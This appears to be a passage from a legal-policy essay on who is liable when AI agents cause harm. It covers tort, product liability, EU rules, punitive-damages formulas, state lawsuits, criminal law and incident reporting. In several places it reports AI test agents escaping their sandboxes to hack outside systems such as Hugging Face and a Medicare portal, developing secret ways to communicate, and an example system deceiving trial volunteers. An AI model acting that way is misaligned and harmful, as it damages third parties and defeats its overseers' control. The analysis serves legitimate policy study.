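The biggest difficulty may be the type of loss. Courts call a loss purely economic when the victim has lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. In negligence cases they mostly refuse to compensate such losses, because they fear that liability would have no limit. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019, after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles had driven residents from their homes. Local businesses that lost customers could not recover the lost income from the gas company. A court could reject the shop's claim for $5 million in lost sales on the same ground, unless the shop can tie those sales to damaged property. Recovering the $3 million depends on whether a court regards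 corrupted files as damaged property, which is unsettled. If the agent had only copied code, the shop might recover very little even if it proved carelessness.

A statute can remove this obstacle. The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion, but it targets people who break in knowingly and bars claims for negligent software design. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would extend the law to AI agents. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. This is still a negligence standard, but the shop would avoid most of the argument about duty and economic loss. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative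 Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

If one of the developer's customers had been running the agent, the shop could also sue that customer. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause allocates liability between the provider and its customer, but it does not bind the shop, which never signed it.

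### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the shop would need to show that the agent was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In principle, the shop would not need to show that the developer was careless.

Companies have long argued that software is a service or a form of expression, not a product. The first important ruling on a chatbot, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, went against them. A mother alleged that the company's chatbots were responsible for her son's suicide. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that the court let her claim go ahead because it concerned features such as the lack of an age check, not the ideas the chatbot expressed. The court did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

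The shop's claim may also fail because product liability applies to those who sell or otherwise supply products, and a developer that runs a prototype on its own computers hasn't supplied one. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was running both models itself. If a customer had bought the agent and accidentally set it loose, the shop could sue the maker as a bystander in many states. The shop's rights could therefore depend on whether the hacking happened before or after a sale, even though the harm would be the same.

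Defect is also hard to establish here. In design cases, many courts require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. An agent that finds security holes well is doing what its designers wanted, so the shop would have to argue that the defect was a missing monitor or off switch. The court would then weigh the cost of the safer design against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless.

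Two proposals in Congress would change some of this. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* summarises the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The Act would define AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue under federal law. Plaintiffs alleging a design defect would still have to show a feasible alternative design, though they could use circumstantial evidence if such defects ordinarily cause that kind of harm. A deployer that had altered or misused the system could be liable, but other deployers could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. A later draft, covered in Mondaq's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*, would drop the requirement to show an alternative design where the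 existing one is "manifestly unreasonable", which would help plaintiffs when nobody yet knows how to build a safer version.

### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, so an AI system is a product whether it comes on a disk, inside a machine or over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider how the product may change by learning after release and whether it meets safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements.

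Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them with the evidence. A victim who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

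A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. Researchers still understand the inner workings of large AI models poorly, so developers will probably rely on this defence. It may be hard to use for reward hacking and other faults developers have described in their own publications.

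The shop cannot claim under the directive, because only human beings can. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that a person uses only for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely economic loss. A shopper whose family photographs the agent had deleted might have a claim, at least if the agent was on the market. The claim would again be harder to bring if the agent was an internal prototype.

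Businesses would have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 to accompany the product rules. It covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A hacked European company therefore depends on national law, which varies. French courts, for example, are fairly open to claims for purely economic loss, while German courts are much less so.

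### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American courts hold people strictly liable for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. These activities are uncommon and create large risks even when done carefully. Weil wants courts to put frontier AI development in the same category. The shop would then need to prove only that the developer's agent had hacked it and that the harm came from the danger that puts AI development in that category.

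Weil favors strict liability mainly because nobody yet knows which precautions are good enough. A negligence rule rewards a company for following best practice, but in a field this young, best practice may not prevent harm. The developer understands its own system better than a regulator or judge does, so Weil would make it pay for the harm and let it choose the precautions. Strict liability may also improve testing. Under negligence, a company that finds dangers in its system creates evidence for future plaintiffs, which gives it some reason not to look.

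It's uncertain whether courts would accept the comparison. The usual doctrine concerns physical harm, but the shop's loss is mostly financial. The activity must also be uncommon, and although only a few companies train frontier models, huge numbers of people use them. A court might therefore call a dangerous test abnormal, but not ordinary use.

Critics also fear that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would do so only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This is persuasive only if the developer receives most of the benefits as well as paying for the harm. If a model helps to cure a disease, much of the gain goes to patients and other researchers, so the developer could hold back a product even though its total benefits exceed its harm. Weil makes a similar point about safety research, which he expects companies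 to neglect because others would share in the benefits.

Another dispute is over how much AI governance should rely on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules in place. Weil thinks liability addresses the central problem directly. But nobody can collect ordinary damages after a large enough disaster.

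### Charging for disasters that nobody could pay for

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. A company that had killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim. Once the possible damages exceed everything a company owns, it has no financial reason to care how much larger the disaster could be.

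Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, after smaller accidents that suggest something much worse could have happened. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers, deceives people into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. The company would compensate them and pay an additional sum, called punitive damages, to reflect the larger risk it took by deploying a system capable of such deceit.

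The size of the extra payment follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a system causes an accident whose victims can be compensated, *q* the probability that it causes a disaster too large to compensate, and *H* the cost of that disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is *q* × *H*. If the company pays an extra award *A* whenever the smaller accident happens, its expected extra payment is *p* × *A*. To make the company bear the full expected cost of the disaster, the two must be equal:

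*pA* = *qH*, so *A* = *qH*/*p*

A hypothetical system might have a 1% chance of causing the smaller accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million. The company pays only in the 1% of cases when the smaller accident happens, so the award must be 100 times as large, or $1 billion, to cover that expected cost.

This changes which precautions are worth buying. If a safeguard halves the probability of the disaster, the award falls to $500 million and the company's expected payment drops by $5 million, so the company gains from any such safeguard that costs less than $5 million. If a measure halves only the probability of the smaller accident, the award doubles to $2 billion but the company faces it half as often, so its expected payment for the award stays the same and it saves only on ordinary compensation.

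Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a more general formula for cases with several plaintiffs and several kinds of accident:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

Here *S* is one plaintiff's punitive award and *N* is the total expected harm that nobody could compensate. *CP* is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the larger risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

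The formula reduces to the simple one, *qH*/*p*, when there is only one kind of accident and one plaintiff. In that case *N* is *qH*, *CT* is *p* × *CP*, and *EP* equals *EA*, so the plaintiff's compensation cancels out. The last term matters when accidents differ in how strongly they are linked to the disaster. In the example above, an accident with a link a fifth as strong as the average would lead to an award of $200 million.

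Weil's explanation of *CT* is somewhat unclear. He defines it as the harm expected in advance, but when he discusses how a jury would estimate it, he says it comes down to the harm the system has actually done. If there has been only one accident and the jury uses actual harm, *CP* and *CT* are the same, and the award is $10 million. The company would face that award only 1% of the time, so its expected payment would be $100,000 for a risk worth $10 million. Weil says he wants companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, and only the definition based on expected harm achieves this.

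The other numbers would be harder to find. Weil suggests that testers could list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether the system is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. Jurors would have to judge the risk as it looked when the company trained or deployed the system, without hindsight. But the award is directly proportional to *q*. If one expert puts the probability of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the awards are $10 billion and $100 million, and no track record exists to show which expert is right. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", the term Weil uses for the cases he has in mind, but a jury would still find it hard to decide what probability of catastrophe to attach to it.

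The proposal also works only if smaller accidents are much more common than disasters. In the example, there are 1,000 smaller accidents for every disaster, so each award is a thousandth of the disaster's cost. If there were only ten, each award would be $100 billion, which hardly any company could pay. Weil accepts this limit and says governments might then need to approve systems in advance, as they do with medicines.

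A company might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, and if it prevented all of them, it would never pay an award. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees this is a danger and relies on the *EP* term to address it, which limits large awards to injuries closely tied to the larger risk. That reduces the incentive to prevent only the small accidents but can't remove it, because a court can only consider accidents that have happened.

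Existing law would block awards of this size. Punitive damages normally require malice or something close to it, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In the shop's case, $1 billion would be 125 times its loss. Weil lists these restrictions and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in current law. His plan probably needs legislation, which might face a constitutional challenge.

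### Insurance, small firms and open models

A large developer could easily pay the shop $8 million. A start-up might not be able to, and its owners would normally lose only what they had invested. A bigger company could also move its most dangerous tests into a subsidiary with few assets. Awarding higher damages doesn't solve this problem, because the company being sued still couldn't pay them.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. Drivers must carry it in most places, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a proposal by Weil for an insurance requirement that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would want to inspect developers' tests and could charge careless developers more. But to set a premium, it would need to know how likely harm was. Moody's notes that insurers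 are used to technologies that spread slowly and produce claims along the way. An AI agent could harm thousands of companies in the same week, before insurers had any claims from which to calculate a premium.

Insurance also pays only up to the policy's limit, and above that limit the insurer has no more reason than the developer to worry about the size of a disaster. Some states, including California, do not allow insurers to pay a customer's punitive damages. In those states the company alone would have to pay Weil's $1 billion award. That strengthens the deterrent for a rich company but does not solve the problem of a company too poor to pay.

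Nuclear power is a precedent for sharing the cost. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plant operators carry insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, and the law caps their total liability. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims, since a company has no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap. He is right about deterrence, but a shared fund would pay some victims who would otherwise get nothing.

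Strict liability and compulsory insurance would burden small developers more than large ones, because small developers have less money to set aside for claims and may face higher premiums. A threshold can exempt them, but it also exempts any dangerous system they build. Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter a model, can't recall copies or monitor their use. If they give the model away, they also have no sales revenue to cover claims. The European directive exempts free and open-source software only if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity, so a company that publishes weights to promote its paid products may not qualify.

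A foreign developer with no assets in the victim's country can ignore a judgment. Weil suggests treaties under which courts would enforce each other's awards. He concedes that liability is a poor way to control governments that build AI, because they can often claim immunity from suit and care less about losing money.

Courts award damages slowly, but this matters less if the prospect of paying makes a developer careful beforehand. However, a company racing its competitors may accept the risk of a distant lawsuit to stay ahead.

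### Rival bills on mass harm

Legislators have proposed both threatening AI developers with liability and offering them protection from it. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the policy group ARI, describes the second approach as giving developers immunity in exchange for steps such as outside audits and disclosure. A company that does not fear a lawsuit may be more open about its practices. But the exchange benefits the public only if those steps prevent more harm than the fear of being sued would have.

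Illinois's SB 3444 would protect frontier developers from liability when their models kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developers acted "intentionally or recklessly". Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the protection extends to cases in which AI helps somebody make a biological or nuclear weapon. In return, a developer need only have a public safety plan, which the bill provides no means of enforcing. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are usually liable for harm regardless of their state of mind.

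OpenAI supported the bill, saying its approach reduces serious risks while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it, calling it "a get-out-of-jail-free card", and backed a rival bill, SB 3261. That bill would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, and would make them liable for some harms to children. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, but Anthropic opposed a protection that would have covered it too.

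*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, takes the opposite position at nearly the same threshold. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. It covers general-purpose models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims and attorneys general could sue, and a developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own.

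The model bill exempts universities, deployers and users, and voids contracts that would make them bear the developer's costs, which relieves small firms of most of the burden. The bill is much stricter on open models. A developer that releases a covered model's weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by a copy or modified version during the next five years. This would probably deter most companies from releasing their strongest models openly. Whether that is a flaw or a benefit depends on how dangerous one thinks those models are.

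In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies licensed by the state certify developers' safety practices. Certified developers would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Lawmakers amended the bill before the governor signed it, so the law now in force may not include these terms.

| Bill | Harm it covers | Effect on the developer | Fate |
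|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Immunity unless it acted intentionally or recklessly | Experts in April 2026 thought it unlikely to pass |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Strict liability | A template of July 2026, with no force unless a legislature enacts it |
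| California SB 813 | Personal injury and property damage, in its original form | A defence for certified developers, in its original form | Signed, after amendments |

Neither Illinois's SB 3444 nor the model bill would affect the shop or Hugging Face, whose losses were far below these thresholds. The bills differ only on disasters, for which SB 3444 would remove the right to compensation when the most people need it. The model bill would grant that right, but a disaster is also when the developer is least likely to be able to pay. Because the model bill does not use Weil's punitive damages, the developer would owe nothing for a near miss.

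### The states' suits against OpenAI

While these bills are pending, state attorneys general are testing older laws in court. They mostly rely on consumer protection statutes and on public nuisance, a doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community. Both let a state avoid some obstacles a private victim faces, including the rule on economic loss.

Florida sued first, filing a complaint against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The complaint makes ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation. The case could set a precedent for chatbots in general because it treats ChatGPT as a product, as The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* points out. OpenAI denies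 that its products were connected to the harms Florida alleges.

Eight more states sued in October, each in its own courts. Seven of the attorneys general were Republicans and one was a Democrat. They mainly allege that ChatGPT harms children and other vulnerable users while OpenAI calls it safe, but some of the lawsuits also mention AI agents. Kansas's complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, refers to agents hacking other companies and developing secret ways to communicate. According to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed way to show this, so such an order could amount to a ban.

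California's suit, filed on 16 November, is the one that deals directly with the Hugging Face attack. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and that the testing was a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), said the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

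The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. The attack mainly affected one company, but the state has to argue that the testing endangered the wider public. Courts have disagreed about how broadly the doctrine applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a nuisance award against an opioid maker.

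California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for them. If it instead counted each person misled by a safety claim as a violation, and a million people were misled, each entity would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. No court had ruled on any of this when IBTimes UK reported on the case. The penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would still have to bring its own claim to recover what it spent on the clean-up.

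## Criminal prosecution, and its effect on the reporting of incidents

The states suing OpenAI don't have to prove that anybody at the company wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor usually would, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. People who fear prison may also keep quiet, which is a serious problem when the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

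### Why an agent's break-in may be nobody's crime

The main US law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose criminal offences are in section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. One offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. Others concern damage, and their maximum sentences depend on the offender's state of mind. Someone who sends a command and intentionally causes serious damage with it can get up to ten years in prison for a first offence. Someone who intentionally breaks in can get up to five years for causing such damage recklessly and up to one year for causing damage by accident.

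The crime therefore requires intent to break in, but not intent to cause damage. A hacker who deliberately breaks into a hospital's server is guilty even if he crashes it by accident. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had told the agents to hack only machines inside the company's own test.

A criminal who uses an AI agent as a tool has no such defence. Under federal law, a person who willfully causes someone else to commit a criminal act is punished as if he had done it himself. Courts have long applied this rule when the go-between was innocent, such as a clerk who unknowingly passes on a forged payment order. Someone who tells an agent to break into a bank's computers is guilty in much the same way, so the gap in the law concerns intrusions that nobody asked for.

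Australian officials ran into the same difficulty over the Medicare portal. The government's taskforce was to consider whether a crime had occurred and whether to involve the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it would look at "what it means to have gained an unauthorised access, albeit in an unintended way", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Under Australia's criminal code, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. That fits the later report that the agent had broken no current law.

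### Ways around the missing intent

A prosecutor might try to prove recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The alarms OpenAI received in May, June and July would be good evidence of it. But under section 1030, recklessness can replace intent only for the damage, so proving it doesn't help if the break-in itself was unintended. State reckless endangerment laws generally cover risks of death or serious injury, and stealing code doesn't put anyone's life at risk.

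The position changes once somebody dies, because manslaughter does not require an intention to kill. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started a wildfire. It paid a criminal fine of about $3.5 million, the maximum, and prosecutors charged no individuals. In Arizona, after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the car's safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In the Hugging Face case, the safety driver's nearest equivalents would be the on-call staff who advised in June that there was no need to stop the test, and they had much less say over the test's design than their managers did.

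A company can also be guilty through its employees. The US Supreme Court accepted this in 1909, and federal courts now convict a company if an employee committed a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense, because American agency law treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. The prosecutor therefore still needs a human who committed the crime.

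Some courts have let prosecutors combine what different employees knew. A federal appeals court did so in 1987 when it upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. Between them, the OpenAI teams that dealt with the alarms knew that agents were escaping their limits. But courts have mostly refused to treat combined knowledge as proof of an intention that no single employee had.

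Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how much easier a prosecution is when people did intend the wrongdoing. Engineers wrote software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and cleaned up its exhaust only then. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements, and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. American courts sentenced two employees to prison, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. Software broke the rules of a test in both cases, but Volkswagen's did so because people had designed it to, and they then lied to regulators about it.

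Congress could also drop the requirement of intent, as it has for contaminated food. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had left sanitation to his subordinates. The Court held that an executive is guilty of such an offence if he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so, unless he was powerless to act. Park was fined a total of $250, but in 2016 another court upheld three-month jail terms for two executives of a company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak.

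This is called the responsible-officer doctrine. It doesn't fill the gap by itself, because it applies where a statute already makes something an offence without proof of intent, and section 1030 does not. Congress would have to create an equivalent offence for AI, such as letting a model under test reach outside systems. The head of an AI company would often struggle to claim he was powerless to prevent the offence, since he can order a test to stop. Critics of *Park* object to jailing people for events they did not know about. This objection is stronger for AI, because food companies know how to keep a warehouse clean, but nobody can yet guarantee that a capable agent will stay in its sandbox.

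A more radical proposal is to treat an agent's acts and intent as the company's own, as corporate liability does with an employee's. The company could then be liable if a court found that the agent had the intent the offence requires, even if nobody at the company did. Inshe.tv, a Ukrainian news site, reports that US senators want to put the "crimes" of programs on a par with those of people, so that a developer can't plead that the machine had no intention. That may be a loose description of Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI hacking, under which liability depends on whether the developer took reasonable precautions.

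The proposal would stop a company from escaping liability by leaving its decisions to software. The agents' own notes from the July attack would have been fairly good evidence. But if prosecutors could use such notes to convict a company, its engineers would have a reason to train models not to write them, and investigators would lose the kind of records that explained the attack. The proposal is also harsher than the law on comparable risks. A farmer whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops must pay for the damage, but the law doesn't treat him as if he had trampled them himself.

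The comparison with employees is also a weaker argument for prosecuting the company than it seems. If a single junior employee had hacked Hugging Face against orders, prosecutors would probably have charged the employee and left OpenAI alone. When an agent does the hacking, the company is the only party left to charge, and the court can only fine it or put conditions on how it operates. Civil courts can already impose similar measures on a lower standard of proof, so a conviction would mainly add stigma and perhaps exclusion from government contracts.

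### What prosecutors have said and done

Federal prosecutors have so far concentrated on people who misuse AI. *Justice Department beefs up focus on artificial intelligence enforcement* (Tucker, 2024) reported that then Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco was about to warn of harsher sentences for people and companies that deliberately used AI in white-collar crime. Prosecutors would also consider how well a company managed AI risks when assessing its compliance program, its internal system for preventing and detecting misconduct. The second policy is more relevant to developers because it takes carelessness into account, though only if a company is already under investigation for something else.

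Trump's Executive Order 14,409 of 2 June 2026 also focuses on misuse. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". An executive order can't create a crime, so section 1030 still requires intent. The order predates the attack on Hugging Face, and "utilizes" suggests a person acting with a purpose. Perez points out that this is the order's only firm authority for interrupting an AI system, and that it can be used only after the event.

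The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force could eventually widen this focus. Attorney General Todd Blanche established it in a memorandum of 13 October 2026, which the department made public on 5 November. Its targets include foreign states, criminal groups and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct", as the National Law Review reports. This could include a developer, but only if its conduct was already unlawful. Blanche spoke of prosecuting people whose use of AI violates the law, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*.

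The task force will also write guidance on prosecuting AI crimes and judging companies' compliance measures. This guidance may matter more to developers than any single case, since they would learn from it which safeguards prosecutors expect. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that Stephen Weiss, a co-chair, wants to use the department's legal tools as a deterrent, strengthen routine reporting of risks and press companies to maintain internal safeguards.

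When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip the notice in an emergency, and according to the memorandum, it should not slow cases down. The National Law Review expects that it will tend to slow them anyway, and notes that it gives a company's lawyers a second office to lobby. The task force has also absorbed an earlier one from January, which CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* describes as a group to fight state laws that burden AI companies. The same body may therefore coordinate the prosecution of a developer while helping to free developers from state rules.

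State officials acted sooner over the Hugging Face hack, but they used civil powers. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer-protection law, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. California's suit is also civil. Florida's investigation is criminal, but it concerns a shooting in which a person intended to kill.

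### Italy's offence of leaving out safeguards

Article 437-bis of Italy's criminal code, which took effect on 30 September 2026, makes it a crime to omit technical safeguards or human oversight when designing, training, producing or marketing a high-risk AI system, whether or not the system then causes harm (Mondaq, *Intelligenza Artificiale*, 2026). The sentence is one to five years in prison if the omission endangers life or safety, and two to eight years if it endangers state security. Tampering with such a system carries two to six years, or three to ten if state security is at risk. People who use a high-risk system in their work commit an offence only if they intentionally omit human oversight.

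Under Italy's new AI offence, a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted to cause harm. Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that controls traffic lights, where a dangerous omission by the maker is enough even if no cars collide. Gross negligence is also enough, though Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di "addestramento" dei sistemi di Ia* reports that it reduces the sentence by between a sixth and a third. LaC News24's *Nel codice penale introdotto il reato sui sistemi di intelligenza artificiale* says that gross negligence applies to tampering as well, but Mondaq and Open limit it to omissions.

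Companies can be liable alongside individuals. LaC News24 gives the fine as "600 to 1,000", presumably counted in the quotas that Italian law uses for corporate fines. At €258 to €1,549 a quota, that would be about €155,000 to €1.55 million, a small sum for a large developer. A court can also suspend a company's permits or bar it from public contracts, which could hurt the company far more.

The offence would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, even if it had been in force. The EU's AI Act defines high-risk systems as those with sensitive uses, such as running traffic or critical infrastructure, and a hacking test is not one of them. Nor did the attack endanger anyone's life. Key4biz's *Deepfake, sanzioni per le aziende* quotes the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, who argued for legislating early because criminal law can't apply to past acts. That is a good reason to act before a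 disaster, but acting early meant that Italy had to guess which systems would be dangerous. The EU has also postponed some of the AI Act's requirements to 2027 and 2028, as Inshe.tv notes, so Italian courts may have to decide which safeguards a developer was already obliged to have.

Another difficulty is how to treat systems that are hard to control. Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026) reports that the 2025 law behind the decree required the government to take account of how much control a person actually had. This protects a junior engineer from blame for a system he could not stop. The new offence mostly prevents a company from using the same argument after building a system that nobody could stop, because failing to provide for human intervention is itself part of the crime.

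### How aviation encourages reports

The main objection to prosecuting developers is that it would lead them to hide incidents. Outsiders noticed the Hugging Face attack, but nobody in Australia had noticed the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. If OpenAI's employees had faced prison for that breach, they might have found reasons to consider the evidence inconclusive and not reported it.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake weeks before and survived, but no warning reached TWA. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a confidential reporting system and had the space agency NASA run it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

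When a pilot reports a mistake, NASA removes the names before sharing the report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reported within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Under a separate arrangement, the FAA does not fine an airline that reports its own inadvertent violation before the agency finds out and then fixes the cause.

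Accidents come under stricter rules. An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately, and the board can compel it to hand over evidence. In return, federal law bars the use of any part of the board's accident report in civil suits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate in finding the cause. Victims can still sue, and they can use the factual findings of individual investigators, but not the board's conclusions. The bar does not apply to criminal trials.

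Denmark offers some evidence that legal protection for people who report their mistakes increases reporting. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers immunity for mistakes they reported, and made it an offence not to report them. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase shows that controllers had been keeping quiet, but not whether flying became safer.

NASA's system is an imperfect model for AI. It protects individuals who fear for their licences, so its closest AI equivalent would protect engineers who report a mistake, not their employer. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve with so few leading AI developers, since a reader could often guess which company a report was about. AI developers may also gain less from one another's reports than airlines that fly the same aircraft, because they build different models, though their agents have found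 similar ways out of their test environments.

### Reporting duties for AI developers

AI developers already have some duties to report incidents, and more are coming. These duties differ most in what counts as an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack probably did not qualify on that ground. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, would cover any loss of control, whether or not it caused harm.

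| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Penalties and protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; reports exempt from public-records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
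| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours | Confidential reporting channel; no protection for whistleblowers |
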